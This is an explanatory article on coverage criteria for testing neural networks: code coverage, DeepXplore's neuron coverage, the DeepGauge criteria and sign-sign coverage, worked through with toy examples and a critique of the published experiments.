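# Neuron coverage and other internal-state coverage criteria for testing neural networks

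## What test coverage measures in ordinary software

Coverage criteria for neural networks are rules that score a set of tests by how much of a network's internal activity they trigger. They adapt code coverage, an older idea from software engineering, which scores tests by how much of a program they run. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the first such rule for networks, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017), a system for testing image classifiers, self-driving software and malware detectors. Other researchers have since proposed dozens more, and they disagree about how useful a high score is. Much of that disagreement is about how well the comparison with ordinary programs holds.

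### Tests, oracles, failures and faults

Testing a program means running it on a set of chosen inputs, called the test suite, and checking the results. Whatever does the checking is called the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Some oracles take almost no effort, such as checking for crashes, since a crash is wrong on nearly any input. Others need a specification precise enough for a computer to check the output against it. According to Barr and colleagues, most industrial testers have no such specification, so a person has to judge each result. Any of these oracles can err. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where the tester passes a program that did something wrong, from a false alarm, where the tester fails a program that behaved properly.

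Pei and colleagues use a bug that appears on one input only, 0xdeadbeef. This is a number in the base-16 notation programmers use, 3,735,928,559 in ordinary digits. Here is a bug of that kind in the software of a door lock:

```
1  def may_enter(is_owner, x):
2      allowed = False
3      if is_owner or x == 0xdeadbeef:
4          allowed = True
5      return allowed
```

The value `is_owner` is true when the owner's fingerprint matches, and `x` is a 32-bit number read from a key card. Only the owner should get in. The second half of line 3 is a back door, perhaps left over from debugging.

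That half-line is the fault, which means the underlying defect. A failure is one wrong output on one input, such as the door opening for a stranger whose card carries that number. One fault can cause many failures. If the programmer had typed `>=` instead of `==`, about 559 million card numbers would open the door to a stranger, but there would still be one fault to repair. With the code as written, a tester who tries random card numbers has one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt of seeing a failure.

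### Three ways to count coverage

Three tests are enough to show how the common criteria differ.

| Test | is_owner | x | Door | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 7 | opens | yes |
| B | false | 7 | stays shut | yes |
| C | false | 0xdeadbeef | opens | no |

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Test B alone skips line 4, so it runs three of the four statements inside the function and scores 75%. Test A alone runs all four and scores 100%, even though it never tests the back door. Glenford Myers, who wrote a classic testing textbook, called this criterion "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

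Branch coverage is the percentage of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. The program has one `if`, which can be true or false, so test A alone scores 50% and tests A and B together score 100%. They still miss the bug, because both tests would give the same results if the third line were correctly written as `if is_owner:`.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. A condition is a true-or-false expression that cannot be split into smaller ones, such as `is_owner`. A decision is the whole expression built from conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the criterion by four requirements. The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, make every decision both true and false, make every condition both true and false, and show that each condition independently affects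 its decision. In the simplest version of the last requirement, the tester changes one condition, holds the others fixed, and sees the outcome change. Tests A and B do this for `is_owner`. For the card number, the tester needs a test that differs from B only in whether `x == 0xdeadbeef` is true. Only test C does, and it opens the back door, so any suite that reaches full MC/DC on this program must open it too.

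A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests against 1,024. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, bases the required coverage on a safety assessment: statement coverage for software at levels A to C, branch coverage (called decision coverage) for levels A and B, and MC/DC for level A, the most critical. Under NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, engineers must similarly achieve MC/DC for the agency's safety-critical code or request a waiver.

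All of these counts depend on how the code is written. If line 3 were split into two `if` statements, each with its own `allowed = True`, statement coverage would expose the back door, because tests A and B never run the second assignment. Counts of existing code also cannot reveal missing code. If the lock should also stay shut at night and the programmer forgot to implement that, tests A, B and C would still score 100% on every criterion above.

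A coverage score also doesn't depend on whether the outputs are right. Test C adds the same amount to MC/DC coverage whether an oracle detects the open door or nobody checks for it.

### What people use the score for

The most modest use of coverage is to show what the tests have left out. Under DO-178B, engineers derive tests from the written requirements and then measure which code those tests exercised. Unexercised code may mean that a test is missing or that the code serves no requirement. For example, the requirement "only the owner may enter" leads naturally to tests A and B, and both pass. The MC/DC analysis then shows that the card number never made a difference, so an engineer inspects line 3 and finds the back door before anyone has run test C. This use needs little theory, because tests give no evidence about code they haven't run.

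Using coverage to decide when to stop testing requires a stronger assumption. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) define a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, a specification s and a test set t and returns a number from 0 to 1. The tester picks a threshold r and stops once C(p, s, t) ≥ r, which only makes sense if reaching r makes remaining faults less likely. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart tried to define the conditions that would guarantee this. They called a criterion reliable if all the suites that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program, and valid if, for every error in the program, some suite that satisfies it can reveal that error. Branch coverage of the door lock is valid but not reliable, because tests A and B reach 100% and find nothing, while tests B and C also reach 100% and find the bug. Researchers soon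 recognised that no computable criterion has both properties, and the field settled for approximations. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of software that passes it "remains unclear", and code coverage has since turned out to be a rather weak predictor of fault detection.

A coverage score can also guide a search for new tests, even if a high score is no guarantee that the program works. In coverage-guided fuzzing, which *TensorFuzz* (2018) carried over from programs to networks, a tool keeps a pool of inputs, makes random changes to them, and adds a changed input to the pool if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. How well this works depends on whether inputs that are closer to causing a failure reach new code. In the door lock program, a card number with three of its four bytes right runs the same lines as the number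 7, so the fuzzer is back to one chance in 4.3 billion. If the program instead compared the card number one byte at a time, in four nested `if` statements, each correct byte would reach new code and the fuzzer would keep that input. Working from the latest input it kept, the fuzzer would need around four thousand random one-byte changes on average to find the full number.

### Three properties people expect of a criterion

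Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, name three properties a coverage criterion should have. Adding tests should never lower the score f, so if suite X is part of suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). The order in which the tests run should not affect the score. The score should also have a known maximum, because without one testers can't read it as a percentage or tell when to stop.

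Statement coverage has all three properties because it ticks items off a fixed, finite list, and later tests cannot untick them. A criterion that measures a continuous quantity can easily lack these properties. Suppose a criterion scores a suite by the variance of some number inside the program. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did and more. Ignoring any test that would lower the score prevents the drop, but then the result depends on the order of the tests.

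Zhu and colleagues list similar axioms, including that an empty suite scores 0 and a suite of every possible input scores 1. Real criteria often break the second axiom because they require things that no input can bring about, so the maximum score is not always reachable. Elaine Weyuker examined a criterion based on the paths between the point where a variable receives a value and the point where the program uses it. On average, 49% of these paths in one group of programs and 56% in another were impossible to execute.

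The three properties are easy to satisfy and have nothing to do with finding faults. For example, the percentage of the alphabet's letters that appear in the tests' file names would satisfy all three.

### Why one input can cover all of a network's code

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives the answer. In a classifier, it has one neuron per label, and the output is the label whose neuron has the largest value. Programmers choose the number of layers and neurons, but a training procedure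 sets the weights by gradually adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two labels. All biases are zero. With a simple output layer W3 added to their weights, the whole thing fits in a few lines, where `@` stands for the multiply-and-add step:

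```
W1 = [[4, 0, -1], [1, -2, 1]]
W2 = [[2, 3, -1], [-7, 6, 4], [1, -5, 9]]
W3 = [[0, 0], [1, 0], [0, 1]]

def network(x):
    h1 = relu(x @ W1)
    h2 = relu(h1 @ W2)
    return h2 @ W3
```

For the input (0, 1), the totals in the network's first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer has activations 3, 0 and 8, the outputs are 0 and 8, and the network picks label 2. For the input (1, 0), the first hidden layer has activations 4, 0 and 0, the second has 8, 12 and 0, the outputs are 12 and 0, and the network picks label 1. The two inputs activated different neurons and produced different labels, but the program ran the same lines of code for both.

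The function contains no `if`, so branch coverage and MC/DC have almost nothing to measure. Writing ReLU with an `if` would hardly help, since the totals 1 and −2 from the first input already take both branches. Full coverage is also easy to reach in large networks. Pei and colleagues measured line coverage on fifteen networks with between 52 and 94,059 neurons. Ten randomly chosen inputs reached 100% on every network, and a single input was enough for most.

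The reason, as the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains, is that the decision logic comes from training rather than from code someone wrote. In the toy network, that logic is all in the three lists of numbers at the top. Replacing those with random numbers makes the answers worthless, but code coverage stays at 100%.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that testers who rely on code coverage assume that inputs running the same code either all pass or all fail. This is only roughly true even for ordinary programs. Tests A and C run the same lines of the door lock, but only C fails. A neural network typically runs the same code for every input, so under this assumption one correct answer would show that the network is correct on all other inputs.

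## Neuron coverage: the share of neurons a test suite activates

Since a single input can run all of a network's code, Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage, or NC, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) likens NC to statement coverage.

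### The definition

Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite, t the threshold, and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. Then

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. At a threshold of 0, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight, so that one test scores 5/8, or 0.625. A second picture can raise the score only by activating at least one of the other three.

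The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper differs from this one because it has the symbol ∀ ("for all") where it should have "for at least one". Read literally, it counts only the neurons that every test activates. Pei and colleagues make their intention clear later in the paper, where they describe a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold "for at least one input". *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the misprint.

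The toy network in Huang and colleagues' survey shows how much the printed definition differs from the intended one. The input (0, 1) activates four of the network's six hidden neurons and the input (1, 0) activates three, with two neurons active on both. The intended definition counts every neuron that at least one test activates, so the two tests together score 5/6. The printed definition counts only neurons that every test activates, so adding the second test lowers the score from 4/6 to 2/6. An empty suite would score 100% under the printed definition, because it contains no test on which a neuron stays inactive.

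The intended definition has all three properties that Kim and colleagues ask for, with a maximum of 1. As with code, though, the maximum may be impossible to reach. The two tests miss only the second neuron in the first hidden layer, whose total is −2 times the second input. If the inputs were pixel brightnesses, which cannot be negative, no input could activate that neuron, and the highest possible score would be 5/6.

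Testers also have to decide what to count as a neuron. For DAVE-2, a self-driving network from Nvidia, Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons and Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. The gap probably comes from how they count filters. A filter is a small set of weights that an image network applies at every position in the picture, producing one number per position. Pei and colleagues count 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small network that reads 28×28-pixel images of digits. They must be counting each filter once, because a single filter produces hundreds of numbers as it moves across such an image. NC figures from papers that count differently are not comparable, even for the same network.

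### How the threshold and scaling change the score

Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with five hidden neurons, one output neuron and one input. At a threshold of 0, four of the six neurons are active and NC is 0.67. At 0.75, only one is active and NC is 0.17. Early studies used thresholds anywhere from 0 to 0.75.

Any threshold above 0 runs into the problem that activations have no natural unit. In the toy network, someone could multiply all the first layer's weights by ten and divide all the second layer's weights by ten. The outputs would stay the same on every input, but the first layer's activations would be ten times larger and more of them would pass a fixed threshold. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled activations within a layer wherever the layers had different ranges:

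scaled = (out − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest activations in that layer, so the weakest neuron gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

*DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed several finer criteria, points out a problem that scaling introduces. The minimum and maximum are computed separately for each input, so the same activation can scale to different values on different inputs. On the input (0, 1), the toy network's second hidden layer has activations 3, 0 and 8, which become 0.375, 0 and 1. On (1, 0), it has 8, 12 and 0, which become 0.67, 1 and 0. An activation of 8 therefore exceeds a threshold of 0.75 on the first input but not on the second.

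The strongest neuron in a layer also counts as active, no matter how weak its response is. Dimming the input from (0, 1) to (0, 0.001) divides every activation in the toy network by a thousand but doesn't change the scaled values.

### How easy full coverage is

Critics of NC often cite an experiment that Sun, Huang and Kroening reported in the first version of *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, picked 25 test images at random for each network, and measured almost 100% NC on all ten.

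Sun and colleagues altered the random images, however, replacing every pixel value of 0 with a random value between 0 and 0.1, with the stated aim of maximising coverage. Their definition of a neuron includes the 784 input pixels, while each network had only three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons and ten outputs. If they counted the pixels towards NC, as the replacement step suggests, the pixels made up between 61% and 92% of all neurons, and a single altered image would have covered practically all the pixels. The experiment does show that someone who wants a high score can get it with 25 images, but it provides little evidence about ordinary random testing.

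In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) describe the result as coming from "25 random test inputs", without mentioning the altered pixels. Their own experiment is better evidence. Running DeepXplore's code at a threshold of 0, they reached 100% coverage of LeNet-1 with two generated inputs, then went on to find many more failures. They also report average coverage of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three digit networks, supposedly at the same threshold. That is exactly the average of three results that Pei and colleagues measured at 0.75, so the threshold was probably 0.75.

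With the thresholds sorted out, the figures for LeNet-1 look like this:

| Tests | Threshold | NC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random digits | 0.75 | 32.7% |
| All 10,000 MNIST test digits | 0.75 | 57.7% |
| 2 generated digits | 0 | 100% |

Whether NC is too easy to satisfy depends mostly on the threshold. At 0, two inputs reach full coverage on this network, so NC can't distinguish a good test suite from a poor one. At 0.75, ten thousand digits leave over 40% of the neurons uncovered, and the tester can't tell from NC whether those neurons need more tests or never respond that strongly. Network size also matters. On ResNet50, a much larger network for classifying photographs, ten random inputs covered only 0.3% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

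### How DeepXplore generates tests

Pei and colleagues wanted to find failures without labelling test inputs by hand. DeepXplore uses several networks trained for the same task as each other's test oracles, because if they disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. Software engineers call this differential testing and had already used it on C compilers and PDF viewers. DeepXplore starts from ordinary unlabelled inputs, called seeds, and changes them until the networks disagree.

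1. Take a seed x that all the networks put in the same class c, for example a photo that they all label as a car.
2. Choose one network at random, F_j, to be the one that should change its answer.
3. Choose a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate how a small change to each part of x would affect an objective, given below, that rewards both disagreement and the activation of n.
5. Adjust this result so that the input will stay realistic, then change x by a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
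6. If F_j now gives a different answer from the others, save x as a test, record which neurons it activated, and go to the next seed. If not, go back to step 3.

The process ends when the saved tests reach the user's target coverage. Step 4 computes a gradient, which lists how fast the objective rises with each pixel. Repeatedly using the gradient to raise the objective is called gradient ascent. DeepXplore adjusts the input and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights for fixed inputs.

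The objective is

obj(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

where the sum runs over all the networks except F_j. F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original class, and f_n(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The weight λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes F_j away from the original answer compared with keeping the other networks on it. The weight λ₂ sets how much the search cares about coverage.

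Suppose three networks each give a photo a 0.9 probability of being a car, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. The first two parts of the objective sum to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the photo lowers the chosen network's probability to 0.3 and the others' to 0.8, these parts then sum to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. If the same change raises the inactive neuron's activation from 0 to 2, the coverage term adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

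The coverage term gives the search no direction for activating a ReLU neuron whose total is negative. Such a neuron still outputs 0 after any sufficiently small change to the input, so its gradient is zero. This may be one reason why Pei and colleagues found some neurons very hard to activate in fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They left those layers out when they timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage. On the remaining layers of the digit networks, DeepXplore took about seven seconds, starting from nine seeds.

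Without limits on step 5, the search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues used three kinds of limit for images. The first allows the search only to brighten or darken the whole image by changing every pixel by the same amount. The second confines changes to one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens. The third allows only small dark patches, to imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore can add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions, but it can't delete entries or change the code, so the app keeps working. PDF files have their own rules about which features may change.

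### What DeepXplore found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. The networks had 132,057 neurons in total. Using 2,000 seed inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the tested network disagreed with the others for the same dataset. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker. DeepXplore took about a second on average to generate each such input on a laptop.

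Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and 33.2% higher coverage than adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network get them wrong. This comparison shows that the search raises coverage, which is one of its goals, but it is not evidence that higher coverage reveals more faults.

Pei and colleagues also used the tests for training. They added 100 of them to the training data of three digit networks, labelled each by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. In another experiment, they trained one network on data in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1s, and a second on the correct labels. DeepXplore generated images that the second network classified as 9 and the first as 1.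 By searching for the training images most similar to these, the researchers found 95.6% of the mislabelled examples.

All of these results depend on disagreement between networks being a good oracle. If every network makes the same mistake, DeepXplore misses it. Pei and colleagues considered this unlikely for networks that different people build and train independently. Sekhon and Fleming observed such shared mistakes, along with false alarms where the oracle flagged correct answers as failures. They add that many tasks don't have several good networks to compare, and that the same experts may have built the ones that exist and repeated their errors.

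DeepXplore can also fail to find disagreements when the networks it compares are too similar. When Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with a copy whose training data differed by one image, it found none within 1,000 steps. It took 257 steps on average to find one when the training data differed by 10,000 images.

### Switching the coverage term off

DeepXplore searches for disagreement and for inactive neurons, so the failures it finds could come from either search or from both. Pei and colleagues separated the two by running DeepXplore on 2,000 random digit images with λ₂ = 0, which removes the coverage term, and again with λ₂ = 1. They ran this comparison three times, measuring NC at a threshold of 0.25.

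| Run | NC, term off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | Distance from seed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

DeepXplore's coverage term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, even at ten times the weight used in the main image experiments. Searching for disagreements alone produced nearly all the coverage. DeepXplore also found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements with the term than without it.

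Pei and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they call diversity. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. That's a reasonable objection, but their alternative doesn't measure variety either. It sums the pixel differences between a generated image and its seed, so two tests can both be far from their seeds and almost identical to each other. In this experiment DeepXplore could only change brightness, so a greater distance meant that it had brightened or darkened the digit more.

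Pei and colleagues did not group the failures by cause, so the experiment does not show whether the coverage term exposed any fault that the search for disagreement would have missed. Counting distinct faults with and without the term would settle this. The thousands of failures in the main results are good evidence for gradient-guided differential testing, but much weaker evidence for neuron coverage.

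### The red nose

The argument for counting neurons is that each one tends to detect something different, so a suite that activates more of them exercises more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons, but two images of the same digit had 74 in common, while two images of different digits shared only 46. A pair of different digits therefore covered about 121 neurons, against 94 for a pair of the same digit. NC does respond to variety in the inputs, at least the kind a tester could also get by including every digit.

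Their main example of why coverage matters again uses the network that sorts cars from faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. Suppose the network labels a picture as a car when both are highly active. A picture of a clown with a red nose would trigger this error, but such pictures are rare, so random testing would probably never find it.

NC would not reliably find it either. Here is a simple version of the network in which the face score equals the nose neuron's activation and the car score is twice the red neuron's:

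| Picture | Nose | Red | Face score | Car score | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | face | yes |
| Red car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | car | yes |
| Clown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | car | no |

Between them, the first two pictures activate both neurons, so NC for this pair of neurons reaches 100%, and both tests pass. Adding the clown picture doesn't change the score. NC records whether each neuron was active on some test, not which neurons were active together, and this failure depends on the combination. A tester who stopped at full coverage could easily release the network with this fault.

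NC also never requires a test on which a neuron is inactive. In this respect it is weaker than branch coverage, which requires both outcomes of every `if`. A suite containing only clown faces would also score 100%, without testing what the network does with a face whose nose isn't red.

Researchers have proposed many other criteria since 2017, and according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), most of them still count parts of the network. Some count combinations of neurons, as the clown example requires. DeepXplore's search might still find the clown, but only if a second network recognises it as a face. The search's coverage term would not help, because it targets other neurons once tests have activated these two.

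## Finer criteria: activation ranges, top neurons and neuron pairs

Neuron coverage counts each neuron as either on or off and measures each one separately. Most of the criteria that followed drop one of these simplifications. Some divide a neuron's activation range into many levels, while others measure which neurons are most active in a layer or how a neuron in one layer affects a neuron in the next. These criteria make full coverage harder to reach by chance, but they also create targets that no realistic input can meet.

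### The DeepGauge criteria

In *DeepGauge*, Lei Ma and colleagues object to using one threshold for all neurons. If a neuron's activation stays below 0.1 on all normal inputs, a threshold of 0.5 makes it look permanently untested. They instead run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Three of their five criteria use this training range:

- k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that at least one test reaches, divided by k × |N|, where |N| is the number of neurons.
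- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their training maximum.
- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) also counts activations below the training minimum. Each neuron has two out-of-range regions, so the score is the number of regions reached divided by 2 × |N|.
- Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
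- Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) looks at which neurons make up the top k in every layer. The score is the number of different combinations that the tests produce.

An example layer has three neurons, A, B and C, each with a training range of 0 to 10. With k = 5, each section is two units wide. One test produces the activations (9, 3, 1) and another produces (1, 12, 1).

| Criterion | What the two tests reach | Score |
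|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 5 | A (at 9) and B (at 12) | 2/3 |
| KMNC, 5 sections | two sections of A, one of B, one of C | 4/15 |
| SNAC | B rises above 10 | 1/3 |
| NBC | one of six out-of-range regions | 1/6 |
| TKNC, top 1 | A is strongest in one test, B in the other | 2/3 |
| TKNP, top 1 | {A} and {B} | 2 patterns |

B's activation of 12 adds nothing to KMNC because it lies outside all five sections. NC is the same whether B reaches 12 or 6.

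Giving each neuron its own range also solves the scaling problem. Rescaling the weights so that a neuron's activations grow tenfold also makes its training range ten times as wide, so KMNC, SNAC and NBC stay the same. TKNC can change, because the rescaled neuron may now have the highest activation in its layer even though the network's outputs are identical.

### Covering the training range

Unlike NC, KMNC requires low and medium activations as well as high ones. A test suite containing only clown faces would leave the lower sections of the nose neuron empty. But KMNC still treats each neuron separately. With two sections per neuron, the ordinary face and the red car already cover every section, so adding the clown face doesn't increase coverage.

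The score depends heavily on the number of sections. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman and colleagues found that the MNIST test digits scored 90.7% on LeNet-5 with ten sections and 59.1% with a thousand. Part of this drop occurs because each test reaches at most one section of each neuron, so full coverage takes at least as many tests as sections. When Ma and colleagues divided each range into 10,000 sections and used 5,000 photographs, the score could not exceed 50%. It was 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 13.5% on VGG-19, another large photo classifier. A low KMNC score may therefore mean only that the test suite is small.

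In a ReLU network, each KMNC section can be reached by some input. One training input gave the neuron its lowest activation and another gave it its highest. If a tester gradually blends one image into the other, the neuron's activation changes continuously, so it passes through every value in between. But an image halfway between a 1 and an 8 shows both digits overlaid and isn't a digit itself. If a neuron responds strongly to closed loops and hardly at all to anything else, such blends may be the only inputs that reach its middle sections, and KMNC will still list those sections as missing tests.

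### Going outside it

By design, no training input can raise SNAC or NBC, because their limits come from the training data. Ma and colleagues argue that faults can also lie outside these limits, and that ordinary test sets neglect these regions. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes structural criteria in general as aiming at cases "that usual test inputs are unable to touch".

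Ordinary inputs can also go out of range. If M training inputs and m test inputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to give a neuron its highest activation, so the chance that a test input does so is m/(M + m). Leaving ties aside, this is also the expected SNAC score. For MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, it is 14.3%. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5, which suggests that SNAC mostly reflected the size of the test set. But LeNet-1, the smallest of the three networks, scored 38.5%, and Usman and colleagues measured only around 1% on their versions of all three, probably because their tool counts neurons or sets the ranges differently.

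By the same formula, a suite would need 540,000 ordinary digits to reach 90%. Most ordinary digits that went out of range did so only slightly. When Ma and colleagues raised each upper limit by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations, SNAC on LeNet-4 fell to 0.7%, or one neuron. A tester who wants a high score practically has to alter the inputs.

Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples generally raised scores on their criteria, and took this as a sign that the criteria could help find faults. But they compared 10,000 test digits with the same digits plus 10,000 adversarial ones. Adding 10,000 new ordinary digits should have raised SNAC to about 25%, and seven of the eight adversarial sets for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 stayed below that. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, didn't raise SNAC on either network, because its adversarial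 examples produced failures without pushing any additional neuron above its training maximum.

Sun and colleagues searched for images that pushed neurons in a large photo classifier above their highest values on the training data. Many of these images fooled the classifier, but the search had to change them much more than it did for targets that didn't require exceeding those values.

SNAC and NBC therefore favour unnatural inputs once the easy targets are covered. If the training data came from a sunny region, a photo of snow could push neurons out of range, and that would be a valuable test. Random static could push the same neurons out of range and get the same score. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes another use of out-of-range activations. Rossolini and colleagues treat them as a reason to trust a network's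 answer less while it is in operation.

NBC also has a problem with ReLU neurons, whose activations can't be negative. If a ReLU neuron was inactive on at least one training input, its minimum is 0 and no input can go below it. If A, B and C are all like this, no input can reach three of their six out-of-range regions, so NBC can't exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues found the same imbalance on VGG-19, where SNAC was 4.6% and NBC was 2.8%. Since NBC is the average of the upper and lower shares, the photographs reached only about 1% of the lower regions.

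### The strongest neurons in each layer

TKNC and TKNP assume that the most active neurons in each layer are the most informative about what the network is doing. TKNC at least takes many tests to satisfy. With k = 1, a layer of 200 neurons needs at least 200 tests, because each test counts only the layer's most active neuron. Ma and colleagues' 5,000 photographs reached 26.8% TKNC on ResNet-50. Full coverage may be impossible, because a neuron that always responds less than another in its layer will never be the most active.

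The number of possible TKNP patterns is finite but grows quickly with k. Two layers of 200 neurons allow 40,000 patterns with k = 1 and about 396 million with k = 2. In practice there is no maximum to aim for. Guo and colleagues list TKNP among the criteria that give a count instead of a percentage.

That count is only informative if different inputs sometimes share a pattern. They often did on LeNet-1, where 10,000 digits produced 76 top-1 patterns. But on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so TKNP was almost equal to the number of photographs. Nearly any new image would add one to the score, whether it showed a rare animal or a dog similar to many already tested.

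### Sign-sign coverage

None of the DeepGauge criteria check whether one neuron influences another. Sun and colleagues adapted this check from MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the decision. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. The sign of a neuron's value before ReLU replaces the true-or-false value, with zero counting as positive.

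Sign-sign coverage, or SS coverage, is the share of neuron pairs in adjacent layers that the tests cover. Two tests cover the pair (a, b) if

1. neuron a has a different sign in the two tests,
2. every other neuron in a's layer has the same sign in both, and
3. neuron b, in the next layer, has a different sign in the two tests.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the same toy network that appears in Huang and colleagues' survey. These are the totals before ReLU for two inputs:

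| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14, 12, 8 |

In the first hidden layer, only the first neuron changes sign. In the second hidden layer, the first and third neurons do. The two tests therefore cover two of the nine pairs between these layers.

This example also shows a weakness in the definition. The second neuron in the first hidden layer rises from 0 to 2, which doesn't count as a sign change. But its connection to the first neuron of the next layer has a weight of −7, so it accounts for all of that neuron's new total of −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the total would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. So these tests cover the pair even though the first neuron did not cause the flip. The problem arises because a neuron can change a lot without changing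 sign. MC/DC avoids it because a true-or-false condition that keeps its value hasn't changed at all.

Sun and colleagues also define three related criteria that replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. In value-sign coverage, for example, the neurons in the earlier layer all keep their signs, but their values change enough to flip the sign of a neuron in the next layer. The tester has to decide how large a change counts.

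Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, apart from totals of exactly zero, because a neuron that changes sign must be active in one of the two tests. It can also require a test more like the clown picture. Suppose the network that sorts cars from faces has another neuron, whose total is twice the red neuron's activation minus the nose neuron's. This total is positive when "car" wins. To show that the red neuron can change the total's sign, a tester needs two pictures that both activate the nose neuron, because the total can't be negative without a nose. One can be an ordinary face. The other must activate both neurons and be labelled "car", as the clown is. A red car that faintly activates the nose neuron would also work, so full SS coverage doesn't guarantee that the tester finds the fault.

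### Solving for the missing test

Ordinary test sets rarely contain the pairs of inputs that SS coverage needs, which differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer. In the digit network where Pei and colleagues compared activations, even two images of the same digit differed in about 20 active neurons. Usman and colleagues measured SS coverage between 5.8% and 44.2% for the standard test sets of five networks. They made the task smaller by counting groups of neurons instead of single neurons.

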